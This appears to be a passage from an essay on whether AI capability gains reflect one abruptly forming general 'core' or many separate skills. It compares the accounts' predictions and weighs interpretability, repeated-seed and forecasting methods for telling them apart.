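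The Riemann proof could help to test it, because a proof that builds new concepts in layers would be close to what Ruthenis means by general intelligence. Nobody can tell yet whether this one does. The original proof was 17 million lines of computer-checked code, and the mathematician Kevin Buzzard says in *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". The mathematician Levent Alpöge, who worked on the proof with Claude, says that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", so the early ideas may have been partly his.

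If the core did form, it had no obvious separate effect on the general trend. The clearest break in that trend since 2023 came with reasoning models, about two years before most of the mathematical breakthroughs, and it did not appear on every measure. The record score of November 2026 was only a few months ahead of the trend. A core might have formed at either time and affected performance slowly, but the trends so far can be explained without one.

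The simpler reading is that these results did not need a core. AI advanced from school exercises to expert problems and then to open ones, and at least some of its proofs reuse known methods in unexpected places. *Riemann is Good News For Alignment* (Snider, 2026) observes that AI did superhuman research before it could act independently across a broad range of real-world tasks, even though developers were training for both. We would expect such a gap if the two abilities develop separately.

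But a core could produce the same uneven pattern. Mathematics requires little besides the core and a computer that can check proofs, while other work also depends on experiments, other people or goals that are hard to specify.

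## Which observations would tell the explanations apart

A smooth rise in an AI system's scores fits at least four accounts of what happens inside it. On the many-jumps account, the model learns many separate skills, each abruptly but at different times, so its average score rises smoothly. On the delayed-core account, one general ability forms abruptly but takes time to improve performance. On the threshold account, the model's internals change gradually, but its performance on a task jumps when some quantity passes a critical level. The average can still rise smoothly if this happens at different times for different tasks. On the smooth account, internals and performance both change gradually.

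These accounts predict different things about a model during training:

| | Many jumps | Delayed core | Threshold | Smooth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Scores on single tasks** | Sudden rises at different times | No change at first, then faster growth on many tasks | Long plateaus, then sudden rises | Gradual rises |
| **Measurements inside the model** | Many separate abrupt changes, each as its task improves | One abrupt change before scores improve | Gradual growth during the plateau | Gradual growth in step with scores |
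| **Repeated runs** | Two groups on each task, made up of different runs | Two groups made up of the same runs on many tasks | Two groups near the critical level | One group |
| **Effect of fine-tuning** | Tasks become easier to teach one at a time | Many unrelated tasks become easier to teach at once | A task gradually becomes easier to teach before its score rises | Ease of teaching and scores rise together |
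| **Correlations between tasks, with data and computing power held fixed** | Only between tasks that share skills | Strong even between unrelated tasks | Only between tasks that depend on the same quantity | No firm prediction |

No single row is enough to tell the explanations apart. For example, sudden rises on single tasks fit both the many-jumps and the threshold explanations, and only measurements inside the model can separate the two. Different explanations may also be true of different abilities in the same model.

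### Too few points on the curve

Suppose a company releases a model every three months, and four successive models score 30, 30, 70 and 70 percent on a test. These results would be the same whether the company's best score jumped on a single day between the second and third releases or rose by almost half a point a day over those three months.

An intermediate score would show which explanation is right, but a release is unlikely to come during the rise. With 91 days between releases, the chance that one falls within a 30-day rise is about a third, and for a 10-day rise it is 11 percent. Guaranteeing three scores during a 30-day rise would require one every ten days, or about 37 a year.

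A delayed core would be even harder to spot, because it should produce a bend in the curve. If a trend of 10 points a year doubles to 20, the new line is only 2.5 points above the old one after three months. If individual models scatter around the trend by 3 points, the gap would take most of a year to clearly exceed that scatter.

More releases would not fully solve the problem, since each new model usually differs from the last in size, data and training method. Checkpoints from a single run avoid this. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) retrained the Pythia language models from new starting points. Each run has 154 checkpoints over 143,000 training steps, so a rise lasting 10,000 steps would usually include about ten of them.

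Even this many checkpoints can be too few. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) measured how much better Pythia models predict a random sequence when they have already seen it once. The advantage was 0.02 nats at step 512 and 9.7 nats at step 1,000, the next checkpoint, so the checkpoints cannot show whether the rise took one step or 488. By step 512, a head that records the previous token had already partly formed but induction heads had not, which does establish the order of events. Howe found the same order in two other families of language models.

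### Training the same model many times

Researchers can also repeat a training run with different random seeds, which set the model's starting parameters and the order of its data. If an ability is all or nothing, some of the resulting models should have it and others should lack it, with few in between.

Whether a test divides models into those with an ability and those without can depend on when it is run. Howe trained 30 small models that differed only in their seeds, and each learned to continue a repeated sequence between steps 5,650 and 7,400. A test between those steps would have found two groups, but a test at step 5,000 would have found the ability in none of the models, and a test at step 8,000 would have found it in all of them.

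Zhao and colleagues found such groups in networks that learned to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?" The training examples fitted two rules, one based on sentence structure and one on word order, so the researchers used new sentences to test which rule each network had learned. Most three-layer networks scored around 70 percent, so they applied neither rule consistently. Most six-layer networks scored 100 percent, and some scored zero.

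In the Qwen2.5 experiment, the copies' losses on multiple-choice questions fell into clusters, but their losses on the training data as a whole formed a single smooth peak, which hid the clusters.

Runs that split into two groups on a task are strong evidence against the smooth account for that task, but they also fit the threshold account. If a gradually growing circuit passes a critical level slightly earlier in some runs than in others, the runs will look completely different for a while. To distinguish many separate jumps from a single core, researchers need to check which runs succeed at which tasks. When half of the runs can do one task and half can do another, about a quarter will do both if the skills are separate, and about half will if a single core supplies them.

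The largest public set of repeated training runs shows no sign of a core that some models have and others lack. It contains 50 Pythia runs, ten at each of five sizes, and van der Wal and colleagues found that accuracy was generally consistent among runs of the same size. The two exceptions, both at the largest size, had sudden spikes in their loss, so unstable training is a likelier cause than a missing ability. However, an ability that forms in only 10 percent of runs would be absent from all ten runs at a given size about 35 percent of the time. The largest models also had only 410 million parameters, so these runs don't test whether such a core forms in larger ones.

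Runs of the same size had similar scores but differed in their answers to individual questions. Their agreement was about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Many separate skills could cause this, but so could guessing on questions the models found hard.

### Measuring change without knowing the mechanism

Researchers must understand a mechanism before they can track it with progress measures like those for grokking, but they can use the local learning coefficient without that understanding. The coefficient measures how tightly the training data constrain a model's parameters near their current values. Many parameters can usually change slightly without making the predictions worse, and a lower coefficient means the model has more of this freedom.

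The definition uses the volume $V$ of nearby parameter settings whose loss is at most $\epsilon$ above the trained model's. As $\epsilon$ shrinks towards zero,

$$V(\epsilon) \propto \epsilon^{\lambda}$$

where $\lambda$ is the coefficient, leaving out a factor that changes much more slowly. Take a model with one parameter. If the loss rises with the square of the distance the parameter moves, $\lambda$ is 1/2, and making $\epsilon$ a hundred times smaller leaves a tenth of the original range. If the loss rises with the fourth power, $\lambda$ is 1/4 and about a third of the range remains. If the parameter has no effect, $\lambda$ is zero and the range does not shrink. In practice, researchers estimate the coefficient by nudging the parameters at random and measuring how much the loss rises on average.

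In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) tracked the coefficient in a language model with about 3 million parameters. They used brief plateaus in its curve to divide training into five stages. In the first stage, the model learned which words tend to follow each other, and in the second it learned common short phrases. It formed one of the induction circuit's two kinds of attention head in the third stage and the other in the fourth. The researchers found no important change in the fifth.

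During the second stage, the heads that would later make up the induction circuit had begun to share information before the model's output or attention patterns measurably changed. This is evidence of hidden preparation, but gradual preparation fits the threshold account at least as well as it fits a delayed core. Hoogland and colleagues also drew the stage boundaries first and then looked for events to match the stages, and they did not show that changes in the coefficient cause changes in the model or the reverse.

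The method is harder to apply to larger models. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, tested it on a Pythia model with about a billion parameters, in which they had already identified 26 of the 144 components as a circuit for choosing the right closing bracket. The standard estimation method moved parameters by several times their usual size and changed the model's predictions, so it no longer measured the area around the trained model. They therefore allowed only changes that preserved the predictions.

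They then measured how steeply the loss rose when they moved one component's parameters. Changes in this steepness tracked changes in the component's importance, with a typical correlation of 0.51. But comparing each component's steepness with the importance of the average component gave 0.50, so most of the match came from a trend across the whole model. A count of tightly constrained directions, which is closer to the learning coefficient, was more specific to each component but barely tracked the growing importance of the components in the bracket circuit (correlation 0.09).

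The coefficient can therefore detect a large change in a small model, but it cannot yet identify which ability has formed in a large model. It could easily miss a core that began as a small part of a model. Ji and colleagues also could not test whether the method detects abrupt changes at this scale, because the model gradually learned to match brackets.

### Removing a mechanism or supplying it early

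An internal change that coincides with better performance may be only a by-product. Researchers can test whether a component matters by copying its activity from one input to another, which Kendiukhov describes as activation patching. They might save a component's activity while the model reads "The Eiffel Tower is in" and insert it while the model reads "The Colosseum is in". If the answer changes from Rome to Paris, the component carries information that the model uses.

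Researchers can also remove information from a model and see what it can no longer do. When Ji and colleagues removed the information about open brackets from the components that supplied it, accuracy fell from 61 to 15 percent. Removing equally large random parts of the components' output left accuracy at 58 to 63 percent, so disturbing the model does not by itself explain the drop.

Barez and colleagues point out that removing a circuit from a finished model shows only that the finished model needs it. To show that forming the circuit caused the ability to develop, researchers have to stop the circuit from forming or make it form earlier, as Olsson and colleagues did with smeared keys.

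It would be especially informative to make a suspected core develop earlier than it normally does. If performance rose immediately, the model already had everything else the core needed, as in Ruthenis's agency overhang. If performance rose only after the model had learned something more, such as additional facts, the core depended on a complement that the model had lacked.

Removing a suspected core should make many unrelated tasks harder to learn. Researchers could test this by removing it, fine-tuning the model on new tasks, and comparing how many examples it needs with the number needed by a model that has lost a different but equally important part. Worse performance on many tasks the model already knows would not be enough evidence, because removing the part that processes input words would have the same effect.

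### Does one factor behind many test scores mean one core?

If models have a core ability, those that do well on one test should do well on others, and they do. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, collected scores for 39 language models released from 2019 to 2025. Nineteen had scores on the same five tests of general knowledge, mathematics, programming and science. A single factor, a weighted average of these scores chosen to capture as much of the variation between models as possible, explained 90 percent of that variation. The equivalent factor in human test scores, *g*, usually explains 40 to 60 percent.

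Part of this simply reflects newer models being better at everything. After Krakauer removed the trend with release date, the factor explained 77 percent. If $K$ tests all correlate with each other at $r$, the share that the common factor explains is

$$\frac{1+(K-1)\,r}{K}$$

Five unrelated tests would give 20 percent. The average correlation that remained after removing the trend was 0.71, which gives 77 percent.

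But shared computing power and data could produce the same result without a core. Suppose history and arithmetic use separate circuits, and both improve with more computing power and data. If these resources account for 80 percent of the variation in scores on every test, any two tests will correlate at 0.8, and a common factor will explain 84 percent of the variation across five tests. Removing the trend with release date does not remove this effect, because companies release small and large models at about the same time.

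Many small skills can also produce a common factor, as the psychologist Godfrey Thomson argued about human intelligence in 1916. If each test draws at random on 70 percent of a large pool of equally important, independent skills, any two tests will correlate at about 0.7, even though none of the skills is general. Krakauer found almost exactly this correlation.

*On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) makes a related argument using a robot that plays handball, badminton and polo. An engineer can train the robot for all three sports and measure how well it plays them without assuming it has a single quantity of athletic intelligence. The example shows that broad ability does not require a single underlying core, but it does not show that AI models lack one.

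The common factor may also have weakened. Krakauer found that, on a set of four tests, it explained 92 percent of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64 percent among models from September 2024 onwards, when reasoning models appeared. This looks more like specialisation than a core beginning to help everywhere. But the later figure comes from only four models, and a core that helped only where its complements were available could also have weakened the correlations.

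Repeated runs with different seeds would be a better test, since they use the same computing power and essentially the same data. If the runs that happened to be good at arithmetic were also good at unrelated tasks, a difference in resources could not explain it. Researchers would have to exclude unstable runs, like the two exceptions among the Pythia models, because a failure in training can make a model worse at everything.

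### Predicting a change before it happens

The main weakness of the internal evidence is that nearly all of it is retrospective. According to the November 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues, researchers usually study a finished mechanism and then search earlier checkpoints for signs of it. Nobody had yet used the local learning coefficient to predict a transition before it occurred. The survey also reports no successful advance prediction of a broad change in capability. The closest results, such as Snell and colleagues' forecasts from fine-tuning, concern particular tests.

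A useless signal can look predictive in hindsight. If researchers try 20 unrelated internal measures, and each has a 5 percent chance of seeming to give early warning by accident, the chance that at least one will is 64 percent. Predicting in advance is hard, as the repeated Pythia runs show. In the two exceptional runs, the parameters began to behave unusually long before accuracy fell. But when van der Wal and colleagues tried to predict final accuracy from part of a run, they needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps for a reliable answer.

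Howe is a partial exception. In the 30 small models, the head that records the previous token formed about 975 steps before the model could continue a repeated sequence. Howe used this to write a rule that predicts a 300-step range in which the ability will appear, and fixed the rule before applying it to 20 new models. Ten were wider and trained on less repetition, and ten learned a different artificial language. The ability appeared within the predicted range in 19 of the 20. The best rule based on training loss gave only about 50 steps' warning.

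Howe also trained models that could not develop the ability, to count false alarms. The rule gave none at first, but in a language where remembering the previous token was useful for another reason, it gave a false alarm in all ten models. A combined rule, which also required early signs of copying in the model's output, gave none in ten, which is encouraging but still compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 26 percent. Halving the learning rate or the batch size also more than doubled the 975-step delay.

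These forecasts worked because researchers already knew how induction heads form, but nobody knows how a core of general intelligence would form. In Howe's grokking experiments, a signal that didn't depend on such knowledge at first looked even better, giving 34,200 steps' warning, but it failed when Howe tested it on new runs.

Researchers could test for a core by tracking how easily a model acquires other abilities. At regular points in training, they would copy the model, fine-tune the copies on 100 examples of each of 30 unrelated tasks, and record how much they improved. The prediction to test would be that these improvements suddenly increase on most of the tasks at once. The researchers would have to define "suddenly" and "most" beforehand.

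The researchers might train 40 models with different seeds, use 20 to find an internal warning sign and save the other 20 for the forecasts. They would also need models in which a core could not form, and 59 of these would have to produce no false alarms for the researchers to be 95 percent confident that the false-alarm rate was below 5 percent. Building these models would be the hardest part, because nobody knows what a core requires. The researchers could use networks with too few layers, as Howe did for induction heads, or training data without any problems that take several steps of reasoning.

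Researchers would then publish the warning rule and apply it to the remaining models during training, alongside a rival rule based only on loss and ordinary test scores. The delayed-core account would gain strong support if many unrelated tasks became easier to teach at once, after the predicted internal change but before ordinary scores improved. If the tasks became easier to teach at different times, many separate jumps would be the better explanation. If tasks gradually became easier to teach and ordinary scores then rose suddenly, that would favour a threshold. If everything improved gradually together, there would be no sudden change to predict.

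A core might not form in models small enough to train a hundred times, so a negative result would be weak evidence about larger ones. Training 40 copies of a leading model would be far too expensive, but a developer could make a few copies of one checkpoint and continue training each with its data in a different order. The copies would share everything learned up to that point, so they would vary less than separate runs. The developer could still forecast publicly, before training resumed, the step at which unrelated tasks should become easier to teach.
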